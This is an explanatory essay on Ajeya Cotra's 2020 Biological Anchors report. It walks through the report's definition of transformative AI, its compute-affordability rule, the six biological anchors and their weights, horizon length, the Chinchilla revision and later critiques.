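# Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Report "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors": Structure and Method

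## What the report asks and how it is organised

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, by Ajeya Cotra (2020), is a draft report on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. TAI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that funds work on catastrophic risks from AI, among other things. She used brains, genomes and evolution as reference points to estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI system, then estimated when somebody could pay for it. Her median estimate was about 2050.

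### Origin and draft status

Forecasts of this kind go back to the 1990s. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described how Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others estimated the computing power of the human brain, extrapolated the falling price of computation, and expected human-level AI at about the time when a brain-sized computer would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early, because a computer that could run a human mind is not much use until somebody has found the program, and finding it takes computation too. In most of her report, she tries to estimate how much computation that search would take.

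Open Philanthropy could use the answer to decide what to fund. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, had written in 2016 that TAI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, and the organisation was already working on that assumption. Cotra wanted to know whether there was a good case for that estimate. If TAI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years, it made sense to spend more on AI risk and to make more specific bets, since a funder could guess which institutions would build TAI and with what sort of model. Had she found no plausible way for TAI to arrive in the next 30 years, she told Filan, slower and broader projects, such as work with high-school students, would have looked better.

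Work on the report ran from about May 2019 to July 2020. Cotra posted it on 18 September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who think about AI risk. It came as four Google documents, with a Python notebook for the main probability distribution and spreadsheets for the rest of the calculation. The report is over 200 pages long with appendices, according to *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's 2022 visual guide to it.

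Cotra released the report as a draft. She told LessWrong readers that the estimates were "very much in flux", that she had written most of it before July and had not yet worked in all the feedback since, and that it might well contain errors. The report grew out of discussions with Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, Dario Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic) and Paul Christiano, but she warned against reading it as the view of either man, and it was not Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". For these reasons she asked people not to spread it in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting the key graphs on Facebook or Twitter without the argument behind them. Some people she had consulted also worried that wide attention to the forecast might encourage work on making AI more capable. Cotra was not convinced, but she respected their judgment and kept the release low-key.

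It is debatable how far the institutional disclaimer separates the report from Open Philanthropy's thinking. In 2021 Karnofsky summarised the report for lay readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* and called it, with some caveats, the forecast he found most informative. Years later people were still arguing over what Open Philanthropy had believed. In the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one participant with some inside view of the organisation agreed that a median of roughly 30 years was a reasonable belief to ascribe to it around 2020, but denied that it had set out to promote that belief. So the disclaimer was accurate about the report's formal standing, but readers who took the report as a rough guide to Open Philanthropy's thinking were not far wrong.

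### What counts as transformative

Cotra quantified the comparison with the Industrial Revolution by defining TAI as AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster. The world economy would then double every 2.5 years (growth of about 32 percent a year) instead of every 25 (about 2.8 percent). Her colleague Tom Davidson, in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives her definition as AI that drives gross world product (the world's yearly output) to grow at about 20 to 30 percent a year, which is nearly the same. The exact cut-off is arbitrary, as Cotra has said.

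Open Philanthropy deliberately left what the AI is like inside out of the definition. It wanted a term for the thing that could go very well or very badly, without first settling whether the AI would be a single program or whether it would have feelings. This makes the definition vague about what is being forecast, which Cotra conceded when Filan raised it.

Defining TAI by growth also sets a high bar, and people who expect very capable AI do not always expect it to meet that bar. In a 2022 tournament described in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave a 13 percent chance that by 2070 there would be cheap AI able to replace human labour fully, or a comparably profound change. They gave 3.75 percent when AI was defined instead by world output growing more than 15 percent in a year. Hadshar notes that the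 forecasters were inconsistent elsewhere, so some of this gap may be noise. The gap still matters for how to read Cotra's dates, because her calculation does not model economic growth. It estimates the cost of a system with roughly human abilities and assumes that such a system would have the economic effect. Epoch AI suspects that she would have used the same biological reference points under a somewhat different definition of TAI. Someone who accepts the cost estimate but doubts the explosive growth can still use her dates as a forecast of when such a system will arrive.

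### Models, training and the narrower question

The system in question is a machine-learning model. A model such as GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Using the model after training is called inference.

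Training a model and running it both consist of arithmetic. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the additions and multiplications, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition whenever the model processes an input, so a network with a billion parameters needs about two billion FLOP per input. Training repeats this over an enormous number of inputs, so the totals get very large. Cotra estimated that the final training run of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. She estimated that this was the most expensive run in any published paper at the time.

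Cotra used these terms to replace the broad question with a narrower one. She asked in what year the computation to train a transformative model might become "attainable for an AI development project". A transformative model is a single trained model that would have an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if many copies of it were run.

Cotra pictured a virtual human, a model that could do a remote worker's job about as well, cheaply and quickly as a person. She thought such a model would be enough for a transformative effect but not quite necessary. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person overall, with superhuman skill at some tasks and gaps at others, as long as releasing it into the economy of the day would set off the acceleration in economic growth.

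The year in which someone can afford to train such a model is a proxy for the year in which TAI arrives. TAI could arrive earlier if several specialised models, perhaps along with some hand-written software, together transform the economy before anyone can train one model that would do it alone. It could also arrive later, because the money might be available before the training data or the simulated environments in which a model practises.

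Training one giant model is a brute-force way to build AI, so Epoch AI describes Cotra's question as giving a "soft upper bound" on the date of TAI. If the brute-force method becomes feasible in some year, any cheaper method would have become feasible sooner. The bound is soft because it holds only if everything other than computation is ready by that year. The case for Cotra's method therefore depends on computation being what developers run short of.

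### Why computation

Epoch AI lists several reasons Cotra had for this. Many of the algorithms that succeeded in the deep-learning boom were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computation to run them on. Scaling laws, empirical formulas relating a model's size, training data and computation to its performance, suggested that more computation brings predictable gains. Training computation had also grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012.

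That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The 44-fold figure measures how much less computation researchers needed to match the score of one 2012 image recognition model. It leaves out new algorithms that made possible what no affordable amount of computation could have done before. The ten-billion-fold figure shows how much more computation developers bought, but the claim that this drove progress depends on the other two arguments. I think the revival of old algorithms is the stronger of the two, because scaling laws describe performance on the tasks researchers measured, and TAI involves much broader abilities.

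Computation also has the practical advantage of being measurable, though that does not make it the scarce ingredient. The obvious alternative is to list what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today, and to extend the line. Cotra calls this "subjective impressiveness extrapolation" and objects that nobody agrees on the vertical axis. She had heard some people argue that AI had automated 0.1 percent of jobs and so was a thousand years away, and others argue that vision, hearing, language and motor control were all solved and only needed combining, which would take a couple of years. Filan pressed her on whether biology then gives false precision to a question that really is that uncertain. Cotra answered that her own range was more like 10 to 80 years than one to a thousand, and that she thought the biological comparisons had justified some of that narrowing.

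A reader commenting under *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that the framework would still work if data were scarcer, provided the requirement was raised a lot and the trend in algorithms was replaced with a trend in data collection. That is formally possible, but the amended forecast would rest largely on the forecaster's own guess, because Cotra can draw on brains and evolution for computation figures but not for a comparable figure on how fast people will gather training data.

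### The affordability rule

The calculation has a demand side and a supply side. On the demand side is the 2020 training compute requirement, the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, shrinks it year by year. On the supply side are the price of computation and willingness to spend, which is the most money any developer would put into the computation for one training run. Training is affordable in year *Y* if

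$$\frac{R_{2020}}{A(Y)} \le P(Y) \times W(Y)$$

where $R_{2020}$ is the 2020 requirement, $A(Y)$ is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020, $P(Y)$ is the number of FLOP a dollar buys and $W(Y)$ is the number of dollars. The three quantities that change with time multiply together, so a tenfold gain in any one of them helps exactly as much as a tenfold gain in another.

Suppose, using round numbers chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic, that in some future year a dollar buys 10^19 FLOP, the most any developer is willing to spend is $10 billion, and algorithms need a hundredth of the computation they needed in 2020. That developer can then buy 10^29 FLOP, which would achieve as much as 10^31 FLOP would have in 2020. At AlphaStar's price of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 10^31 FLOP would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world's output for a year.

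Cotra does not claim to know the requirement. She gives it as a probability distribution, and an extremely wide one, covering about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The computation available in each year, on the other hand, is a point estimate, a single number. The chance that training is affordable in a given year is therefore the share of the distribution that lies within reach. If a quarter of it lay below 10^31 FLOP, the chance in the example would be 25 percent. (In the actual model the rate of algorithmic progress differs between the biological hypotheses, so Cotra applies the rule to each and combines the results by weight.)

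The resulting curve therefore does not reflect uncertainty about hardware prices or budgets. A reader who doubts those inputs has to change them and rerun the calculation. Cotra supplied a template spreadsheet for this, as well as conservative and aggressive forecasts alongside her best guess.

The rule also counts operations without considering how long they would take to run. Filan pointed out that 10^30 FLOP on a machine doing 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 10^5 days, or nearly three centuries. Cotra replied that developers can spread much of the work over many machines at once. A model that needs 100 million data points may learn well from batches of 100,000, and would then need only 1,000 sequential steps. She thought this would probably solve the problem for the low and middle parts of her distribution, but was unsure about the high end, where each piece of feedback requires a long stretch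 of experience. Correcting for this would make some of the later dates later still, but would barely change the near-term probabilities, which Open Philanthropy cared about most.

### The four parts

Three of the four documents deal with the requirement. In Part 1, Cotra sets out the framework and definitions and estimates how much computation a transformative model would use while running. She measures this in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words, about what a person reads in a second. With this unit, a model doesn't count as larger just because it runs faster. A model that runs on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads 1,000 times as fast performs as many FLOP per subjective second as a human.

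In Part 2, Cotra reviews theory and experiments on how much training data a model needs as its parameter count grows, and how much experience it must go through before it gets useful feedback. Part 3 introduces the biological anchors, six hypotheses that each tie the training requirement to a quantity found in biology. Three are neural network anchors, which differ in how long the model waits for feedback, and the others are the genome, lifetime and evolution anchors. Cotra weights the six and combines them into the single distribution for 2020. She leaves the supply side to Part 4, where she projects algorithmic progress, computing prices and spending to estimate dates, and answers objections.

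## Evidence from the brain and machine learning: the neural network anchors

Cotra places about two-thirds of her weight on the three neural network anchors, which differ only in how long the model takes to get feedback. For all three, she starts with the brain's computing power, infers how large a model of similar power would be, and estimates how much training a model of that size would need.

### From the brain to a 2020 model

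Cotra took the brain estimate from a 2020 Open Philanthropy report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods to work out how many FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain's abilities. One way to reach the central figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s is to count synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each fires roughly once a second, and the estimate counts one firing as one to ten FLOP.

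Neurons may also do complicated things internally. But there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so, as Cotra told Filan, a neuron's internal processing would have to cost over a thousand times as much as a synapse's firing before it dominated the total. Many people find this too simple for such an impressive organ. Carlsmith went looking for places where more computation might hide and found most of them implausible. Cotra accepted that, while allowing a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty. (Whether the brain is a sensible reference point at all is a separate dispute.)

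The brain figure needs adjusting before it can serve as the size of a transformative model. A forecaster in 1980 would have arrived at the same 10^15, and using it unadjusted would have meant assuming that the algorithms of 1980 were as efficient per FLOP as those of 2020. So Cotra asked how the neural networks of 2020 compared with what evolution had produced.

Cotra also compared human technologies with their counterparts in nature. Eyes are smaller and cheaper to make than cameras and have many more megapixels, if visual acuity is converted to pixels. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. Paul Christiano had compared energy use across such cases and found human designs two to three orders of magnitude worse. Cotra also compared machine-learning models with animals whose brains do similar amounts of computation. AlphaStar uses about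 as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call it about as sophisticated as a bee. GPT-3 uses somewhat more and seemed to her more sophisticated.

The bee comparison suggests little or no penalty for 2020 networks, while the energy figures suggest a penalty of a hundredfold or more. The bee comparison also relies on a judgement of impressiveness, which Cotra distrusts when other forecasters use it. She settled on a penalty of about two orders of magnitude, then subtracted one because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, leaving 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She also widened the distribution a great deal at this step, so the factor of ten matters less than the spread around it.

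### From computation to parameters

A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). Cotra expects 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second to be enough. People speak and read a few words a second, so a model that handled one word per pass could keep up at a few passes per second. A fighter pilot reacts in about a tenth of a second, so matching one would take about ten passes per second.

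Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model running on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra uses a ratio of about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. She chose a fairly high ratio because models with fewer parameters need less data, which gives researchers a reason to keep the parameter count down.

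The ratio reflects how networks were designed in 2020, and designers can change it. For example, in a mixture-of-experts model, each input uses only a small share of the parameters. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) suggest measuring the size of such models in FLOP per forward pass rather than parameters. That measure would be awkward for Cotra's next step, which derives the amount of training data from the parameter count.

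### The training formula

Cotra estimates the computation for training as

$$\text{Train FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second and $P$ is the number of parameters. The term $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points needed, with $K$ and $\alpha$ estimated from experiments. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one data point.

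The exponent α sets how quickly the amount of data needed grows with the number of parameters. At α = 1, a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the data, and at α = 0.8 it needs about 6.3 times as much. Many theoretical results imply α = 1, which Cotra took as a weak starting point, but experiments have produced both lower and higher values. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) found 1.39 across a variety of tasks.

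Cotra leaned towards the Kaplan result because Kaplan's team studied a question closer to hers. They asked how much data a model needs to reach a given performance, and used regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its examples. Hestness's team asked how much data it takes before a model can no longer overfit, and did not use regularisation. Cotra set the median at 0.8, with a wide spread.

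Based on existing language models, the median version of this law gives about 10^13 data points for 3 × 10^14 parameters. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, training would take 10^29 FLOP for every second of horizon. Cotra's distributions are centred closer to 10^30, probably because she multiplied whole distributions, while this calculation multiplies only their medians. The calculations below for her three horizon categories use 10^30.

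| Anchor | Range of H | Middle value of H | H × 10^30 | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | about 30 seconds | 3 × 10^31 FLOP | about 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | about 3 × 10^4 seconds (8.8 hours) | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | about 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | about 3 × 10^7 seconds (1 year) | 3 × 10^37 FLOP | about 10^38 FLOP |

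(Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours as the bottom of the long range. This must be a slip, since she also says that each range spans three orders of magnitude.)

The simple sum is within about a factor of three of every median. Her short and long medians differ by seven orders of magnitude, six of which come from H.

### Chinchilla and the exponent

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind remeasured the scaling law for language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually known as the Chinchilla paper after the model they trained. They asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computation *C* should divide it between a larger model and more data. If the best model size grows as *C* to the power *a*, the best amount of data grows as *C* to the power 1 − *a*, and so

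$$\alpha = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

Kaplan's team had found *a* to be about 0.73, which gives the 0.37 above. Hoffmann's team found about 0.5, which gives α = 1.

A common rule of thumb from Chinchilla is to train on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. At that rate, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 data points, and training takes 6 × 10^31 FLOP per second of horizon, 60 times the figure in the table. Cotra therefore counted Chinchilla as a reason to expect TAI later, though other changes to her thinking that year outweighed it.

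Several readers thought it was backwards for Chinchilla to increase the computation needed for TAI. The paper showed developers how to get a better model from the same computation, and anybody who preferred the old method could still use it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explained that the discovery ought to bring actual dates forward, unless data runs short, but that it pushes the Bio Anchors date back because the framework fixes the parameter count. Cotra's forecast is for a model that takes as much computation to run as a brain, however good smaller models become in the meantime.

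Her reading makes sense if a brain-sized model is needed and should be trained on the best amount of data for its size. Another commenter questioned whether the brain itself gets the best amount of data for its size. An animal can only double its data by living twice as long or by passing twice as much through its neurons, so brains may have evolved to be larger than an engineer with plentiful data would make them. If so, a smaller network with more training might do as well. Others replied that a larger network learns more from each new example, and that learning quickly is much of what people mean by intelligence.

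The critics seem right about the direction of the real-world effect, because a method that reaches the same performance with less compute cannot delay anyone who is free to ignore it. The change within Cotra's calculation may not be as large as a factor of 60, because her distribution for α was broad and, as nostalgebraist noted, already put substantial probability on exponents of 1 or more.

Data may be the tighter limit. One reader compared an estimated 3.2 trillion tokens of public text with the median requirement of 22 trillion data points in Cotra's model. Under the Chinchilla rule of thumb, the requirement would be nearly 2,000 times the available text. Developers can also use audio, video and human feedback, or train less efficiently on less data.

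### What counts as a data point

The range of H is so wide because feedback on a data point can come immediately or take years. In examples Cotra gave Filan, a language model gets feedback as soon as it predicts a word, while a StarCraft model plays for ten minutes before it gets any. A student may work on a problem for an hour before checking the answer. In evolution, the feedback is whether an animal has reproduced, and it comes after years of life.

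Horizon length differs from noise. Suppose a model classifies images but gets feedback on only one answer in ten. It needs more images, but it can process them all at once because no answer depends on the one before. A model learning to make coffee has to walk to the kitchen, put the pot on and wait, and parallel processing can't remove those steps. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as current ones, but she would not assume the same of horizons, which had already grown from about seven seconds in the Atari games of 2015 to several minutes in StarCraft and Dota 2.

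#### Why short horizons might be enough

Cotra thought that models trained on short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of the economically valuable work people do. Her main example was a telephone agent. Developers would train a language model on internet text, then on transcripts of customer service calls, and then improve it with reinforcement learning (training by reward) based on ratings of its answers. A call lasts a few minutes, but she expected the effective horizon to be shorter, since much of the difficulty is producing sensible English and most replies depend only on what the customer just said. Programming looked similar, because a developer can reward code that runs and passes its tests.

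She also listed ways to shorten longer tasks. Human judges can reward a step that they expect to pay off later, much as adults praise children for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-range behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's Dota 2 system won games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

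#### Why meta-learning might need long ones

The argument for long horizons starts from how slowly machine-learning models learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while AlphaStar trained for 400,000 subjective years. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. Cotra thought that to transform the economy by itself, a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, since it would keep encountering work its training had not covered.

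Researchers had used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, for decades without making it dramatically more data-efficient. Cotra doubted that they would design a replacement by hand. She expected them to use meta-learning instead, in which stochastic gradient descent trains a model that has its own, better way of learning. Each data point is then an attempt to master a new skill. Evolution selected animals for learning ability over generations of months or years, so she took a period of that length as the naive default for H.

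Cotra argued that cost explained why, if meta-learning works, nobody had shown a model learning a new video game as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million, and the resulting model would have little commercial value.

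That answer is less certain than it looks because it depends on the value of *K*. The calculation uses *K* = 1,700, which would give the transformative model about 6 × 10^14 data points, some 60 times the 10^13 in the worked example. The smaller constant implied by 10^13 would reduce the cost of the video-game model to about $4 million, which a large laboratory could easily have spent.

Real training would mix horizons, and the effective (average) horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. Cotra tried a simple model in which a fraction *q* of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes with *q* = 0.8 and 4.4 years with *q* = 0.2. She began the project expecting long horizons to dominate and ended it very uncertain whether they would.

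### Cotra's change of mind in 2022

Two years later Cotra leaned towards short horizons, mainly because she had lowered her estimate of how capable a model needed to be. She now thought a model much less capable than a virtual human could be enough if it automated most of machine-learning research and engineering, since AI that sped up its own development many times over would soon lead to AI that could do the rest.

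Such a model could be smaller and might not need to learn new skills efficiently. Programming has plenty of training data, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking behind the experiment. One commenter objected that computing power limits even many small-scale AI experiments, so automating the researchers might speed up research much less than Cotra supposed.

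Cotra had seen little sign that meta-learning was becoming more efficient. GPT-3 could pick up a task such as translating into French from a couple of examples, but a bilingual person would see the pattern at once, so this involved hardly any learning. She also discounted EfficientZero, which took a couple of hours per game to work out, for example, that the paddle moves left and right, when a person would need a minute at most. A reader replied that the person has already spent years watching objects move. This is a fair objection to comparing people with models that start from nothing.

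Cotra also gave separate weight to "GPT-N", a training run that needs about as much compute as scaling a language model up to roughly the size of a brain. H is then about one second, compared with 32 seconds at the middle of her short-horizon range, and the requirement falls to about 10^30 FLOP by the arithmetic in the table. She still expected developers to add reinforcement learning, but on far less data.

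### Measuring the effect of horizon length

Cotra assumed that training data grows in proportion to H. Hilton and colleagues later tested part of this assumption with a toy task in which a model labels handwritten digits and gets an immediate reward for each correct answer. They lengthened the horizon artificially by making the training algorithm credit each reward to earlier actions as well as the latest one. Those earlier actions did not affect the reward, so a longer horizon only made it harder to tell which action had produced it. They varied the horizon *h* from 1 to 256 steps and counted how many attempts the model needed to reach 99 percent accuracy.

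The number of attempts closely followed a straight line that does not pass through zero:

$$\text{attempts} = a + b\,h$$

Here *a* reflects the difficulty of the task and *b* the added difficulty of working out which actions earned the reward. If *a* is 100 times *b*, raising *h* from 1 to 10 adds only about 9 percent to the attempts, whereas strict proportionality would multiply them by ten. Growth becomes roughly proportional only when *bh* is much larger than *a*, and the team did not know whether that happens in realistic tasks. Taken alone, the result suggests that training on long horizons takes less compute than Cotra assumed. But her effective horizon also covers rare or noisy rewards, which the digit task left out, along with any need to explore.

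The same study gives her framework some support. Across the digit task, several simple video games and a one-against-one version of Dota 2, the best model size grew with computation at exponents between about 0.4 and 0.8, a range that includes the earlier results for language. The multiplier varied so much that a model of a given size needed around 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the shortest-horizon version of the digit task. Something like H therefore does seem to differ greatly between tasks, while the exponent stays in a similar range. The researchers warned against relying on their exact exponents, and an extrapolation as long as Cotra's is very sensitive to them. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a later paper on training AI agents, is less cautious. It cites the finding that horizon length changes the multiplier but not the exponent as a principle to build on, although that finding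 comes from the digit task.

Estimating H for a real job is harder. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, contrasts balancing a pole, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. Using the company's horizon in the formula would probably overstate the compute needed for training, because people learn most of the job from much quicker feedback, and developers can likewise do most of the training on short tasks. Nobody knows how to break a job into such parts and weigh them. The researcher doubted that anyone could improve much on Cotra's broad ranges, but favoured the shorter ones because developers had often turned long problems into short ones.

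Predictions across smaller increases in computation have improved. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) used small runs in two game environments to accurately predict the results of runs with up to 100 times the computation. By comparison, Cotra's short-horizon median is about 100 million times the computation of AlphaStar's final run.

H is also different from the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, meaning that a finished model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. H concerns how long a model waits for feedback during training, so it would be wrong to put 27 hours into Cotra's formula.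 A model that got feedback on every word would have an H of about one second, even if it could complete day-long tasks afterwards. METR's figure bears on Cotra's question only indirectly. If models trained mostly on short feedback can do such tasks, the case for long-horizon training is weaker, but checking whether they were trained that way requires knowing how long their reinforcement learning episodes lasted.

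## Other biological anchors and how all six are weighted

The neural network anchors take one quantity from biology, the brain's computing power, and estimate the rest from experience with machine learning. The other three anchors rely more on biology, using the length of a human upbringing, the size of the genome and the history of animal life. Cotra gives these three a combined weight of one quarter.

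### The lifetime anchor

Cotra assumes that a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a newborn to peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. This is only ten times the computation used in AlphaStar's final training run, and at the same price per FLOP it would have cost about $10 million.

Cotra doubted that 2020 algorithms could learn as efficiently as a child, so she raised the lifetime anchor's estimate about a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP. Her correction to the brain's computing power had been only tenfold. She made a larger one here partly because existing models already needed the equivalent of 100 to 10,000 human lifetimes of experience. A larger model also needs both more computation to run and more training data, so making a model ten times larger raises its training compute roughly a hundredfold.

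Christiano's comparison of natural and human-made things pointed the same way. Growing an adult brain is more like manufacturing a product than running it, and human designs lag nature by three to five orders of magnitude on manufacturing cost, compared with one to three on energy use. Evolution may also have given babies a feel for faces, objects and language that a model would have to use computation to learn. Cotra says she chose three orders of magnitude somewhat arbitrarily, and she gave the distribution a long tail towards higher values.

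Cotra saw two ways the lifetime anchor could be right, though she thought both unlikely. A model thousands of times smaller than her brain-sized one might be enough for transformative AI if it also got feedback every few seconds, or a brain-sized model might learn from far less data than the scaling laws implied.

### The genome anchor

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each can take four values and so holds two bits, which makes 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Cotra treats each byte as one parameter. The idea is that evolution searched through short genomes that build brains, rather than through all possible ways to wire a brain, and researchers might manage something similar.

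The model still performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Evolution needed about a generation to test a genome, so she sets the horizon between 1 and 32 years, with a middle value of about 1.7 × 10^8 seconds (a little over five years). With one data point per parameter, training takes

$$10^{16} \times 1.7 \times 10^{8} \times 7.5 \times 10^{8} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{33}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Her full distribution has a median of about 3 × 10^33.

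Cotra doubted that anyone could build such a model soon. It would perform over ten million FLOP per parameter every second, far more than an ordinary network. Researchers who knew how to get good results from so few parameters would already have done it to save money. She preferred a looser reading, in which the genome's size indicates how much of an ordinary network's training has to come from long-horizon experience.

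Mice are a problem even for that reading, because their genome is about as large as ours. If genome size determined the training cost, a model that learns new video games as fast as a person would take 10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8 = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That would cost less than $3 million, compared with Cotra's estimate of $200 million for an ordinary network. Researchers had tried to build such models without success, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

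One early reader thought Cotra was wrong to match the genome to a network's trained parameters. Adults know much that is not in their genes, so the trained parameters correspond to synapses. The genome corresponds to the design of the network and its learning algorithm, which developers settle by hand and with small experiments. OpenAI trained the largest GPT-3 only once. The reader guessed that 10 to 100 full training runs would be enough to find a good design, which would put the compute requirement only one or two orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor. The reader had no data to support that guess, but the analogy is closer than Cotra's to how developers work.

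### The evolution anchor

For the most expensive anchor, Cotra adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 10^16 seconds. For the amount of computation at any one time, she uses nematodes, tiny worms of which some 10^20 to 10^22 are alive today. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she assumes 10^4 FLOP/s per worm:

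$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Today's seven billion people contribute about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the 10^25 from nematodes. There were no people for most of evolutionary history, so the average ancestor in Cotra's calculation is about as simple as a nematode.

Engineers could probably produce intelligence with less computation than natural selection would take. Natural populations were as large as their habitats could feed, which would waste computation in a simulation, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Cotra nevertheless left the median at 10^41, partly to make up for things she had not counted, such as the computation needed to simulate the DNA of very simple ancestors, but she skewed the distribution towards lower values.

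The forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that the count also leaves out the animals' environment. A developer who reran evolution would have to simulate food, terrain, weather and bodies, which might take more computation than simulating the brains. Cotra expected environments to need little computation, because supplying text takes almost none and a video game takes about as much as the model playing it. This is easier to accept for the other anchors than for a replay of evolution, although one defender suggested that the replay might consist of fairly simple games played for a very long time.

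In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify Sempere's objection but made little progress. They instead calculated upper bounds from energy, by converting the sunlight that reaches Earth into FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body. This gave 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP respectively, both slightly below Cotra's median.

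These bounds are hard to reconcile with the amount of sunlight Earth receives. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, 600 million years of sunlight would power more than 10^47 FLOP, so the lower bounds can hold only if a tiny share of the energy counts. A limit on what living things computed also does not establish how much computation a developer would need to simulate their surroundings.

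The dispute hardly affects Cotra's median, because the evolution anchor is already far above the median and raising it further would not change the median. The dispute does matter to anyone who treats 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound.

### Ruling out what developers could already afford

Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability of very low compute requirements. If a $1 million training run like AlphaStar's, or a somewhat larger one, could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have done it already, or at least had a massive economic impact with something close to it. She set the probability of requirements below 10^23 FLOP to zero, left probabilities above 10^27 FLOP unchanged, and phased out the reduction evenly on a logarithmic scale in between, so a requirement of 10^25 FLOP keeps half its original probability.

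This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime distribution and 10 percent of the short-horizon one, and less than 5 percent of each of the others. What was left of the lifetime distribution had a median of about 10^28 FLOP. Cotra also held the loss against the anchor when she chose its weight. (She calls it almost a factor of two, though losing 30 percent is closer to a factor of 1.4.)

A reader of the draft thought this was one-sided. Although the deep-learning boom may have been smaller than one would expect if TAI were one order of magnitude away, it was much bigger than one would expect if TAI were fifteen orders of magnitude away, so the high anchors should lose probability too. Cotra's framework partly answers this objection. It implies that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she saw no obvious conflict with what they could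 do. That comparison is too rough to determine how large either correction should be.

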